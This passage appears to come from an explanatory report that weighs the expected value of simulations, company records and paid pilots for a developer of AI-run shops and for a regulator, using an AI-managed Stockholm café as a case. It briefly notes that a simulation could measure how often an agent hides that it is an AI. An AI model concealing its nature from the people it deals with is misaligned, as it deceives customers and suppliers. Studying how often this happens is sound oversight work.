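| Regulator: pilot with paid suppliers | 20% | $20 million | $2 million | $2 million |
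| Regulator: company records | 15% | $20 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |

The developer should run the simulations first. The shop is barely worth running, and would lose money on average if its chance of changing the decision were below 3.4 percent. That chance is probably highest for the first shop in a new line of business and falls with each similar one. By the time Petersson found the office machine "a bit boring", running it for another month was unlikely to change anyone's mind. The café was only the second store, and it added perishable food and Swedish permits, so it was a better use of the money than another snack machine.

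A much larger gain, G, wouldn't necessarily justify running the shop. If the decision concerned contracts worth $100 million, G might be enormous, but results from a shop that sells $5 snacks would have almost no chance of changing that decision.

For the regulator, the simulation comes last, because it could measure how often an agent hides that it is an AI but not how many hours real businesses lose. Public incident databases don't yet provide that information. The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry that doesn't represent the organization's official view, reports both that the café has caused no direct harm and that it has led directly to violations of labor rights.

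The ranking of the regulator's other two options, the company records and the pilot, depends on how much of the records it can see. If the companies released only averages, and the chance that their records changed the decision fell from 15 to 10 percent, the records would be worth $1.5 million, less than the pilot. A regulator with the legal power to inspect the full records should probably start with them, while one without that power has a much better reason to pay for a pilot.
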